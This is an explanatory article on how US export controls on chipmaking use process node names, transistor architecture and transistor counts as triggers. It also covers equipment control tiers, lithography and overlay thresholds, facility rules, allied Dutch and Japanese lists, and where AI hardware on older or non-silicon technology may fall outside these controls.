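# Export controls on chip manufacturing that depend on process node and transistor count, and the AI hardware they may miss

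## How chips are made and how US export controls reach the factory

US export controls on chip manufacturing require companies to get a government licence before they supply certain chip factories, or before a factory ships certain chips to certain customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The current controls date from October 2022 and mainly target China. The government's stated purpose was to restrict China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture" high-end chips with military uses, as quoted by the law firm Thompson Hine (2022) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls*.

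US export controls on buying chips depend mostly on how fast the chip is. The controls on manufacturing depend instead on whether the process belongs to the 16/14 nm generation or a later one, whether the transistors lie flat in the silicon or stand up from it, and, since January 2025, roughly how many transistors the finished package holds.

Those are features of conventional silicon chips at the leading edge, and some AI hardware does not share them. Companies and laboratories have built AI processors on older silicon processes, processors that multiply matrices with light, and superconducting circuits that contain no transistors. A rule's wording may not cover such a device, but the gap matters only if the device could supply enough computing power to be useful to a buyer.

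### From a design file to a packaged chip

To make a chip, engineers at a design company such as Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm first describe a circuit in specialised software, which turns it into a layout of shapes for each layer of the chip. Most design companies own no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips.

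The foundry builds the circuit on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, by repeating much the same cycle of steps. It deposits a thin film of material on the wafer and coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light onto the resist in the pattern of a mask, a plate that carries one layer of the layout. Developing the resist leaves parts of the film bare, and etching removes them. Other steps implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat. A leading-edge wafer takes dozens of masks and many hundreds of steps over several months. The foundry builds the transistors first and then, on top of them, the metal wiring that connects them.

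A few companies supply the machines, including ASML in the Netherlands for lithography, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In the export rules, a company that runs these machines is a "front-end fabricator". The law firm ArentFox Schiff explained the term in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* by referring to the three processes just described: photolithography, etch and deposition.

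A finished wafer holds from a few dozen large chips to thousands of small ones. After a first round of tests, a saw or laser cuts it into separate dies. Packaging then mounts one or more dies on a base with electrical contacts and seals them. Some foundries do this themselves, but often an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), such as Amkor or ASE, does it. An AI accelerator sold as a single chip usually combines one or more logic dies, which do the computing, with stacks of fast memory made by another company.

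This division of labour gives each company only partial information about the finished chip. The foundry knows which process it ran, but it may not know what the circuit can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule that put new duties on foundries, notes that contracts can bar a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. If an OSAT does the packaging, the foundry may never learn how many of its dies went into each package.

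### Nodes, transistor shapes and density

A transistor in a logic chip is a switch. Voltage on one terminal, the gate, allows or blocks current through a strip of silicon called the channel. In a planar transistor, the channel is flat and the gate sits on top of it. This design worked for decades, but as channels got shorter, the gate had less control over the current, and transistors leaked when they were supposed to be off. Chipmakers responded by making the channel non-planar. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate wraps around three sides of it. In a gate-all-around transistor, the newest type, the channel is usually a stack of thin sheets, and the gate completely surrounds each one.

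A process node is the name of a manufacturing generation, such as 28 nm, 16 nm or 5 nm. The number once roughly matched a measurable length on the chip, but it no longer does. On a "5 nm" process, neighbouring gates sit about 50 nm apart. Node names also differ between companies and don't correspond neatly to transistor shape. Intel used FinFETs in its 22 nm generation, while TSMC still made planar transistors at 20 nm. When TSMC switched to FinFETs at 16 nm, it largely kept the wiring dimensions of its 20 nm process, so transistor density rose less than one would expect from the new name.

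Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is closer to a physical quantity than a process node's name is, though it varies with the kind of circuit. It matters because die size is limited. A standard lithography machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, so an ordinary die can be no larger than 858 square millimetres. A large die of 800 square millimetres holds 24 billion transistors at a density of 30 million per square millimetre, and 80 billion at 100 million. A designer limited to the lower density has to use more dies to get the same number of transistors.

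Smaller transistors have also needed less energy. Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance *C* at a voltage *V*, which takes energy proportional to *CV*². If a new generation shrinks every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their old values, capacitance falls to 0.7 and *V*² to 0.49, so each switch takes about a third as much energy. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast, so that area can do nearly three times the work for the same power.

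Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it broke down in the mid-2000s, when voltage could not fall much further without excessive leakage. Later nodes have kept improving, partly because FinFETs leak less and tolerate lower voltages, but the gain per generation is smaller. A wafer gets more expensive at each node, but for decades the number of transistors on it grew faster than its price, so each transistor got cheaper. Since about the 28 nm generation, the fall in cost per transistor has slowed, and people in the industry disagree about how much of that decline remains.

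Packing transistors densely also helps AI chips by keeping more of the work on one die. Fetching a number from outside the die takes far more energy than multiplying it, so a design that spreads its work over many older dies uses more energy both to move data between them and to run their less efficient transistors.

### How American law gets into a foreign factory

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the rules BIS uses to control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They cover exports from the United States, onward shipments between other countries, and transfers within a country.

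The simplest export controls apply to items on the Commerce Control List. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed item to any destination that its entry restricts. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment and components. In 3B090, an entry for chipmaking machines, the B stands for production and test equipment. BIS created both entries in the first rule of the series, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

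End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. Under the October 2022 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if it knows that the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a factory in China that makes sufficiently advanced ones. Whether chips count as sufficiently advanced depends partly on the process node and the shape of the transistor. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, unless the factory's owner is headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, in which case it reviews them case by case.

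A companion provision requires US citizens and companies to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, for example by servicing a foreign-made machine, even when the goods involved are outside the EAR. BIS dropped the usual condition that the citizen or company must know of a weapons use, arguing that China's policy of fusing its military and civilian industries makes it hard for a supplier to tell where a chip will end up.

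Without the foreign direct product rules, these controls would have limited reach, because many of the relevant factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere, and their output never passes through the United States. Under these rules, an item that a foreign company makes abroad falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. The item must also belong to a class that the rule names, and the transaction must involve a named destination, end use or customer.

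In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List, its register of organisations subject to special licence requirements. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries making chips for those companies would now need a BIS licence to deliver them. A Taiwanese foundry therefore needed US government approval to supply these Chinese customers.

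US export controls reach foreign chip factories through the American machines they use. BIS holds that nobody can produce chips at the advanced nodes without US technology, software and tools. But factories running older processes also use a lot of American equipment, so a 28 nm chip can meet the rules' US-origin condition just as easily. If such a chip escapes the controls, it is because it falls outside the product classes that the rules name.

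### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS first controlled what goes into Chinese factories, and later turned to what foundries elsewhere make for customers who may be fronts for Chinese buyers. The entries up to January 2025 draw on the history in BIS's foundry rule.

- October 2022: BIS listed advanced chips and some chipmaking machines, and restricted supplies and American support to advanced chip factories in China.
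- October 2023: BIS revised the performance thresholds for chips and gave foundries warning signs to look for, including a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.
- December 2024: BIS, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), controlled more equipment, added high-bandwidth memory and wrote new foreign direct product rules.
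- January 2025: BIS issued the foundry due-diligence rule, under which it presumes that certain logic chips are controlled AI chips until someone shows otherwise.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from that January. This left doubt about the foundry rule as well, and in August 2026 the chairman of the House China committee was still asking for its enforcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.
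- September 2025: BIS extended its controls on certain listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended the change that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- January 2026: BIS, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved some finished chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
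- April 2026: BIS, in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), moved a deadline for chip designers under the foundry rule from 13 April to 31 December 2026.
- November 2026: BIS, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrowed the ways to overcome the foundry presumption, restricted overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.
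- December 2026: Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) described opposition from six EU governments. Its backers hoped to pass it inside the annual defence bill and give allies 150 days to comply, as 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

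### The assumption behind the triggers

The manufacturing controls are based on the belief that useful amounts of AI computation require leading-edge logic chips, and that a country cut off from leading-edge factories therefore cannot do much of it.

In the October 2022 rule, BIS justified targeting advanced nodes mostly on grounds of efficiency. It wrote that chips with "smaller physical dimensions" are a security concern because they run faster, store more data and compute more efficiently. It repeated a figure from an August 2022 rule that gate-all-around transistors operate 50 percent faster than "bulk technologies", and added that they are inherently resistant to radiation, which is useful in satellites. BIS linked speed to modelling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles, which take heavy computation, and to AI for military decisions and for surveillance.

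These comparative claims explain why a buyer would prefer a 5 nm chip to a 28 nm one, but they do not establish that the older chip is inadequate, because a buyer with enough money and electricity can use more of the older chips. BIS came closer to claiming necessity in January 2025, when it wrote that advanced computing chips "are necessary" for frontier AI capabilities "because of the high processing power needed". But in that passage, an advanced computing chip is one that exceeds a performance threshold, whatever process produced it. For conventional silicon, the physics of switching makes it reasonable to infer that high performance requires small transistors, but that inference goes beyond what BIS wrote.

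BIS uses the process node and transistor count because a designer can misstate a chip's performance, whereas a foundry can verify the node immediately and check the transistor count with the packaging company. Both are good proxies for performance as long as performance comes from packing in more and smaller transistors. They are less reliable for large quantities of chips made on older nodes, and they could fail for a processor that does its arithmetic with light or superconducting junctions.

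It is harder to say how much computation would be enough to worry about. The November 2026 rule gives one benchmark, though it was written for a different purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule sets the threshold for "significant" computing at an overseas data centre at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so an alternative technology could pass the threshold and still provide far less computation than a frontier developer needs.

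## What the rules count as an advanced node

BIS reserves its strictest manufacturing controls for factories that make "advanced-node integrated circuits". It introduced the term in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), to replace criteria that it had written out separately in several provisions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, as they stood in August 2026, a chip belongs to the class if it meets any one of these tests:

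- A logic chip qualifies if it uses a non-planar transistor architecture, or if its "production" technology node is 16/14 nm or less.
- NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, qualifies if it has 128 or more layers.
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, qualifies if a memory cell takes up less than 0.0026 square micrometres, if the chip stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if a die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked dies.

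In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the DRAM limit at a half-pitch of 18 nm (half the distance between neighbouring parallel lines) without explaining how to measure it. In December 2024, it switched to a cell area of 0.0019 square micrometres and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, both based on an industry roadmap. The area assumes a standard layout in which a cell covers six squares, each one half-pitch wide, so an 18 nm half-pitch gives 6 × 18², or 1,944 square nanometres. Six weeks after that change, BIS widened both limits because the roadmap's figures came from a "theoretical model" and did not match the memory that factories produced. By the same formula, the new area limit corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm. BIS still relies on the roadmap for logic chips.

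### A node name taken from an industry roadmap

The October 2022 rule used the term "technology node" without defining it. One commenter objected that the term has no consistent technical meaning. It could refer to the smallest feature a machine can print or to various pitches, and techniques such as double patterning, which prints one layer in two interlaced exposures, let a machine produce finer features than its makers intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed and added a note that "technology node" refers to the "Node Range" figure in a white paper from the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). Engineers from companies, universities and laboratories write this forecast under the IEEE, a professional association. In January 2025, BIS gave "16/14 nanometer node" its own definition, with the same reference, for use in the foundry presumption.

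The note settles less than it appears to, because "Node Range" is the roadmap's term for the names the industry already uses. In the IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), the "Node Range" line of the table lists "5", "3", "2.1" and so on, in quotation marks, beneath a separate line of measured pitches. The roadmap says these numbers "do not correspond to any meaningful and measurable quantity" related to transistor density.

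In their account, a node was originally the half-pitch of the tightest metal wiring. Until the 1990s, this was also about the length of a transistor's gate, so one number indicated both density and speed. Each generation cut the node to about 70 percent of its previous value, which halved the area. In the late 1990s, manufacturers began shrinking gates faster than wires. Some companies then averaged the two dimensions, and others used the gate length alone. Eventually, companies simply set each new node's name at 70 percent of the previous one. In data on Intel and TSMC from SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, gate length matched the node name down to 500 nm, was shorter than the name from there to 32 nm, and became longer when FinFETs arrived.

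The "5 nm" chips of 2020 have a metal pitch of 36 nm, which puts them in an 18 nm generation under the old definition. If BIS had adopted that definition, the node part of its logic test would not have covered them, because 18 nm is above the 16 nm limit. The node part works only if "16/14 nm" means what the industry calls 16/14 nm.

The definition does not state a gate pitch or a metal pitch. *More Moore* (Badaroglu, 2015), a set of draft slides for the ITRS, the predecessor of the IRDS, proposed names such as P70M52, which means a gate pitch of 70 nm and a metal pitch of 52 nm. Those are the dimensions of Intel's 14 nm process. TSMC's 16 nm process has pitches of 90 and 64 nm, so a rule that used Intel's dimensions as its limit would not have covered it.

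### Node names against measurements

The table compares node names with pitches. Intel and TSMC published the figures for their own processes, Samsung's come from a forum post on SemiWiki, and the last two rows come from the IEEE roadmap. The area of a basic logic cell is roughly proportional to gate pitch times metal pitch, so the inverse of that product estimates density. The last column shows how density would have risen if the node name were a real length. Both density columns take Intel's 22 nm process as 1.

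| Process | Transistor | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Density from pitches | Density suggested by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 22 nm | FinFET | 90 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TSMC 20 nm | Planar | 90 | 64 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| TSMC 16 nm | FinFET | 90 | 64 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Intel 14 nm | FinFET | 70 | 52 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Samsung 10 nm | FinFET | 64 | 48 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| "5 nm" generation (2020) | FinFET | 48 | 36 | 4.2 | 19 |
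| "3 nm" generation (2022, forecast) | FinFET or gate-all-around | 45 | 24 | 6.7 | 54 |

Between 22 nm and "5 nm", the names imply a nineteenfold increase in density, while the pitches imply about a fourfold one. Pitches understate the real gain somewhat, because designers have also made cells shorter by running fewer wires across them. By Intel's figures, density rose from about 15 million transistors per square millimetre at 22 nm to 37.5 million at 14 nm, a factor of 2.5, compared with the 2.0 implied by the pitches. Shorter cells therefore explain only part of the gap between names and pitches. Names are also an unreliable way to compare companies. BIS treats TSMC's 16 nm and Intel's 14 nm as the same generation, but Intel's process is about 1.6 times as dense when estimated from the pitches.

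BIS draws the line between TSMC's 20 nm and 16 nm processes. The two processes have the same pitches but differently shaped transistors, a difference that the architecture half of the test picks up.

An engineer can check the transistors' shape by cutting through a chip and examining it under an electron microscope. A factory that relabelled its 14 nm FinFET process "22 nm" would therefore still be covered, because its transistors would still have fins. The major foundries all moved to FinFETs at 16 or 14 nm, so for ordinary silicon the node and architecture criteria cover nearly the same processes. The node criterion adds only planar processes labelled 16 nm or lower, and the architecture criterion adds only non-planar processes labelled above 16 nm.

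### Borderline silicon processes

Planar silicon at 28 nm or 22 nm falls outside the definition because its transistors are flat and the draft roadmap slides list 32/28 nm and 22/20 nm as separate ranges from 16/14 nm. The Commerce Department draws a different line in its conditions on US chip subsidies. Under the eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, a logic chip counts as legacy only if it is of the 28 nm generation or older, which for a planar transistor means a gate length of at least 28 nm. A planar 22 nm chip is therefore neither "legacy" under the subsidy rules nor "advanced-node" under the export rules.

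The definition covers 22 nm FinFET chips because it includes the words "non-planar transistor architecture". Intel introduced this process in 2011, and it is the least dense in the table. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) describes a published 22 nm chip whose tightest wiring has a half-pitch of 40 nm, about the practical limit for a single exposure with the immersion lithography machines of the time. TSMC's planar 20 nm process packs transistors more tightly but falls outside the definition, so if BIS cares about density, the definition covers the wrong one of the two. This probably makes little practical difference, since a factory that can make fins at 22 nm already has much of the expertise it needs for 14 nm.

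The hardest cases use fully depleted silicon on insulator (FD-SOI). An FD-SOI transistor sits in a film of silicon on top of an insulating layer. The film is so thin that a gate on top can control the whole channel without wrapping around it, which gives a flat device some of the benefits of a FinFET. GlobalFoundries sells a 22 nm version and announced a 12 nm one in 2016. STMicroelectronics and Samsung announced an 18 nm version in 2024.

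Whether FD-SOI is "non-planar" depends on the meaning of "architecture", which neither the definition nor its notes explain. The ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) lists FD-SOI separately from FinFETs and other multi-gate transistors, and applies "non-planar" to the multi-gate kind. It groups the two together when discussing electrical behaviour, because in both the gate controls a thin, lightly doped channel. But "architecture" more naturally refers to a transistor's shape than to its electrical behaviour, so FD-SOI is most likely planar, and whether it counts as an advanced node then depends on the node name.

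On a plain reading, the 18 nm process falls outside the threshold of "16/14 nanometers or less". The reference to node ranges makes this uncertain, because the draft slides go straight from 22/20 nm to 16/14 nm, and an 18 nm process could be assigned to either.

A 12 nm FD-SOI process also counts as an advanced node on the same plain reading, even though its transistors are flat. The foundry might object that "12 nm" is a marketing name and that the process's pitches are closer to those of an older generation. The definition doesn't specify a pitch, so BIS would have no agreed measurement to use in its answer. The foundry could also rename the process "20 nm", and it is unclear what in the text would stop the new name from taking the process outside the definition. BIS could still settle an individual case through an advisory opinion, which is a written answer to a company's question about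 how the rules apply.

The logic test does not specify whether a stack of bonded dies is one integrated circuit or two. If a manufacturer bonds a 7 nm computing die to a 28 nm die that handles power and connections, the 7 nm die is still an advanced-node chip by itself, but the status of the stack is unclear. BIS addressed stacking for DRAM in a note to the definition, which calculates density by dividing a stack's total capacity by its footprint, so stacking raises the density that counts. There is no equivalent for logic, and two bonded 28 nm dies remain 28 nm however many transistors they contain. The transistor count in the January 2025 rule covers the whole package but includes only logic dies made at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors, so it would include the 7 nm die and leave out the 28 nm one.

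It is unclear whether the end-use control on advanced factories covers a factory that only bonds finished dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded assembly, testing and packaging from the control, provided that these steps "do not alter the integrated circuit technology level", but it did not define "technology level". If the term means the node, bonding finished dies never alters it, but if it means what the finished product can do, stacking them might. BIS told companies in doubt to request an advisory opinion.

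### The case for a simple line

Most industry comments on the October 2022 rule were more about how to apply the definition to a particular factory than about its exact limits. Several companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish a list of the factories it considered covered, since two suppliers could investigate the same Chinese customer and reach opposite conclusions. Another commenter warned that suppliers who could not tell whether a factory was covered would abandon legal sales or lose them while waiting for a licence. BIS shared both concerns. It said it would add companies to the Entity List as it identified them, but that the list would never be complete and suppliers would still have to do their own checks.

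The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024) also asked BIS to explain or revise several provisions on gate-all-around transistor technology, where the controls are based on the transistor's shape.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends node names as practical because a foundry can verify them. It described the January 2025 rule as an attempt to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules". A density limit would track computing power better, but density varies with the type of circuit, so BIS would have to specify a standard circuit and a way to count its transistors. The DRAM episode shows how easily such a limit can go wrong, but BIS could correct the DRAM limits by changing two numbers, which is not possible with a disputed node name.

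The argument from verifiability is strongest when the foundry is trying to comply. TSMC knows what its 16 nm process is and has little reason to misname it. But under the controls on supplies to Chinese factories, the supplier must judge the node, while the factory has the information and a motive to understate how advanced the process is. The node name is then only as reliable as the factory that reports it. The shape of the transistors is better evidence, because the supplier can check it by examining the factory's chips.

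## Controls on chipmaking equipment

US export controls on chipmaking equipment depend on both the machine and the factory buying it. The Commerce Control List describes machines by technical parameters, which a seller can check against its own specifications. Section 744.23 of the EAR applies according to what the factory makes, so it depends on the definition of an advanced-node chip and on the seller's knowledge of the factory, which is often limited.

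### Three tiers of equipment

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the first of these machines in entry 3B090. A year later, it moved them into two older entries, 3B001 for manufacturing equipment and 3B002 for test and inspection equipment, and added more types of machine. In December 2024, it divided the equipment again by whether factories also need it for older chips.

The parts of 3B001 and 3B002 aimed at China now cover machines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers exclusive to advanced-node production or specifically designed for it. A seller needs a licence to send one to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even a factory that makes only 28 nm chips. Two newer entries, 3B993 and 3B994, cover machines that BIS thinks also have "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production". These require a licence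 only for "Footnote 5" companies, which BIS has marked on the Entity List because they support, or could support, advanced chip production in China. Entries 3B991 and 3B992 cover more ordinary equipment, which most Chinese buyers can get without a licence unless they are on the Entity List or section 744.23 applies.

BIS created 3B993 partly by moving seven kinds of tool, including some older lithography machines, out of 3B001, because factories already used them at many nodes. The December 2024 rule mostly tightened the controls but made it easier for unlisted factories making older chips to buy these tools.

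### The lithography formula

Any lithography machine whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm falls under 3B001. That covers extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of 13.5 nm and which only ASML sells. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm or longer, and for these BIS applies two tests. The first estimates the smallest feature the machine can print:

minimum resolvable feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

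The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer, and a wider cone prints finer detail. A "dry" machine has air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps the aperture below 1. An immersion machine fills the gap with water and reaches 1.35. K reflects how fine a detail the factory's process can print at a given wavelength and aperture, and BIS sets it at 0.25. The machine meets the first test if the formula's result is 45 nm or less.

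| Machine (193 nm light) | Numerical aperture | Result with K = 0.25 | Result with K = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 1.35 | 36 nm | 50 nm |
| Dry | 0.93 | 52 nm | 73 nm |

BIS lowered K in the formula from 0.35 to 0.25, which brought existing immersion machines within the 45 nm limit but left dry ones outside it. With K at 0.35, neither machine in the table met the test. A 193 nm machine would have needed an aperture of 1.5, which is more than water allows.

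The lower value is also closer to what factories do. In theory, 0.25 is the limit for printing regular lines in a single exposure. The ITRS's practical limit for immersion machines, a half-pitch of 40 nm, corresponds to a K of about 0.28.

This test does not separate advanced factories from mature ones, because factories also use immersion machines to make 28 nm and even 45 nm chips. BIS therefore added a second test, "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier. An immersion machine with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less falls under 3B001. One with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm falls under 3B993, and one with an overlay above 2.40 nm falls only under the general entry, 3B991. ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors fall under 3B001, and the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i fall under 3B993.

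Overlay matters most in double patterning and its extensions. Two passes reduce a half-pitch of 40 nm to 20 nm, and four reduce it to 10 nm. In wiring with a pitch of 36 nm, the lines and the gaps between them are each about 18 nm wide. If the second set of lines lands 2.40 nm off target, the gaps on either side of a line become 15.6 and 20.4 nm. With an error of 1.50 nm, they become 16.5 and 19.5 nm. The machine with the larger error produces more short circuits and other defects, but production doesn't suddenly become impossible at any particular overlay.

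A factory can also avoid some of the alignment problem by using self-aligned patterning, in which it coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film, removes the line and uses the remaining film as the new pattern. The film's thickness sets the spacing. The factory still needs good overlay to cut the lines in the right places and connect one layer to the next, but part of the difficulty shifts from lithography to deposition and etching.

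The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that older lithography machines can make advanced-node chips this way, so it also restricted products that improve them. 3B993 includes certain equipment that measures overlay to within 0.5 nm, and stand-alone machines that measure a wafer's shape so the lithography machine can correct for it. It also includes any product designed to raise the hourly output of a controlled DUV machine by more than 1 percent, and a companion entry covers software that does the same. Output matters because a layer that takes four exposures occupies the machine for about four times as long.

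### Etching, deposition and inspection

Many of the other entries come in pairs, with a strict version in 3B001 or 3B002 and a looser one in 3B993 or 3B994. The table gives examples from the December 2024 text.

| Step | Licence for all buyers in China | Licence for Footnote 5 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Removing silicon germanium | Etches it at least 100 times as fast as silicon | No equivalent |
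| Directional etching | Pulsed power, gas switching under 300 milliseconds, at least 20 temperature zones | Pulsed power, gas switching under 500 milliseconds, at least 10 zones |
| Depositing silicon-carbon insulators | Openings under 35 nm, pitch under 45 nm | Openings under 70 nm, pitch under 100 nm |
| Depositing DRAM insulators | Holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide | Holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide |
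| Heating the wafer | No equivalent | Above 1,000 °C for less than 2 milliseconds |
| Inspection and measurement | EUV masks and mask blanks | Wafer defects of 21 nm or smaller; software for measuring non-planar transistors |

The entry for equipment that removes silicon germanium is closely tied to gate-all-around transistors. To make one, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon germanium, then etches away the silicon germanium to leave the thin silicon sheets of the channel. Making planar transistors doesn't involve this step. The entries for EUV pellicles (the films that keep dust off a mask) and for machines that coat wafers with EUV resist are just as specific, because both are useful only with an EUV machine.

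The 45 nm pitch limit in the insulator entries is tighter than the 52 nm metal pitch of Intel's 14 nm process, which already counts as an advanced node. Another 3B001 entry applies to insulators on wiring with a pitch below 24 nm, the value the IEEE roadmap forecast for "3 nm" chips. Some entries that apply to all of China therefore cover only processes well beyond the 16/14 nm line. The looser 100 nm limit includes Intel's 22 nm process, which has pitches of 80 and 90 nm, and TSMC's planar 20 nm process.

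3B993 and 3B994 also contain tools that BIS associates with non-planar transistors but describes in more general terms. For example, plasma doping puts impurity atoms into the sides of a fin, but the entry specifies the machine's power sources and wafer size without mentioning fins. Several of these entries apply only to machines for 300 mm wafers, so they don't cover tools for the 200 mm wafers that many older and specialised factories use.

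A few controls don't depend on the transistors. 3B001 covers machines that etch the holes for through-silicon vias if the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide and the machine is fast and uniform enough for mass production. BIS chose these figures to describe advanced packaging, including memory stacking. 3D992 covers design software for combining several dies in one package if it can plan their layout and simulate the dies and package together. Neither entry depends on the dies' process node, so a Chinese company trying to build a fast processor from many stacked 28 nm dies could need a licence for both the etching machine and the software.

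### What the factory makes

A machine that is not listed in 3B001 or 3B993 can still need a licence because of where it is going. The end-use control on advanced Chinese factories covers anything that a seller knows is for making chips at such a factory, even if those chips are not advanced, according to BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (section 744.23, as last updated in February 2025).

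Suppose a building has one production line for 14 nm FinFET chips and another for planar 28 nm chips. An etching machine for the 28 nm line needs a licence just as one for the 14 nm line does. If the 28 nm line were in a separate building, the seller could usually supply the same machine without a licence, even if the same company owned both buildings.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats each building as a separate facility, except when buildings are connected so that chip production can run across them. If either of two connected buildings makes advanced-node chips, the seller must treat both as one facility unless it can show that its customer's building takes no part in making them. BIS directs sellers to settle the question by requesting an advisory opinion. A company planning a new site can avoid the problem by keeping its mature lines in an unconnected building, but it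 then loses the savings from sharing equipment between lines.

A seller that does not know whether a factory makes advanced-node chips still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in the list's electronics category, but not for ordinary goods. BIS still presumes denial for Chinese-owned factories, but it now presumes approval for factories in China with American or certain allied owners, instead of reviewing each case. It reviews an application case by case if a foreign product outside the controls does the same job.

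A Chinese factory that makes only mature chips, and is not on the Entity List, can therefore buy many chipmaking tools. US rules let it buy 3B993 and 3B994 machines without a licence, including immersion lithography machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm, although the country that makes the machine may have its own requirements. The 3B001 tools in the table do need a licence, and BIS reviews applications case by case if nothing else about the sale requires a licence. The seller would also have to explain why a factory that makes mature chips wanted such a tool, because BIS lists a mismatch between the tool and the factory's chips as a warning sign that the factory makes advanced chips or plans to.

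In December 2024, BIS created a narrow licence exception for factories on the Entity List that do not currently make advanced-node chips. It excludes everything in 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the factory is not using the equipment to make advanced-node chips. Only one listed company was eligible at the time, and BIS expected about 306 shipment notices a year.

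Section 744.23 also restricts supplies to China's own equipment makers, regardless of process node. A seller needs a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to China for developing or producing chipmaking equipment, including the ordinary equipment in 3B991. That entry covers even lithography machines that print features just under 2.5 micrometres, a size that chipmakers reached around 1980. The United States therefore lets Chinese factories that make chips at mature nodes buy many foreign machines, but makes it harder for Chinese companies to build equivalents.

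### The Dutch and Japanese lists

ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese, so the US controls depend heavily on what those two governments do. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims broad authority over foreign machines. It presumes that almost any chip was made in a factory with American tools, so it treats a single chip in a machine as a sign that the foreign direct product rules cover that machine. But it exempts most shipments from a list of allied countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. Other countries can qualify for a similar exemption from the China-wide requirement by listing the same items and reviewing licences in the same way.

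Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of equipment used in cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection. The Dutch list took effect that September. It was shorter and concentrated on lithography and a few deposition processes, reflecting what Dutch companies make. Neither list names China. Japan offers simpler procedures for a group of trusted destinations, and the Netherlands requires licences for exports outside the European Union.

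The Netherlands at first used the same 45 nm and 1.50 nm limits as the United States, but in September 2024 it extended its licence requirement to immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm. On paper, the Dutch rule is now stricter for an NXT:1980i, because ASML needs a Dutch licence to send one to any Chinese factory, while the US entry requires a licence only for Footnote 5 companies. How much the Dutch rule restricts sales depends on how the government decides each application.

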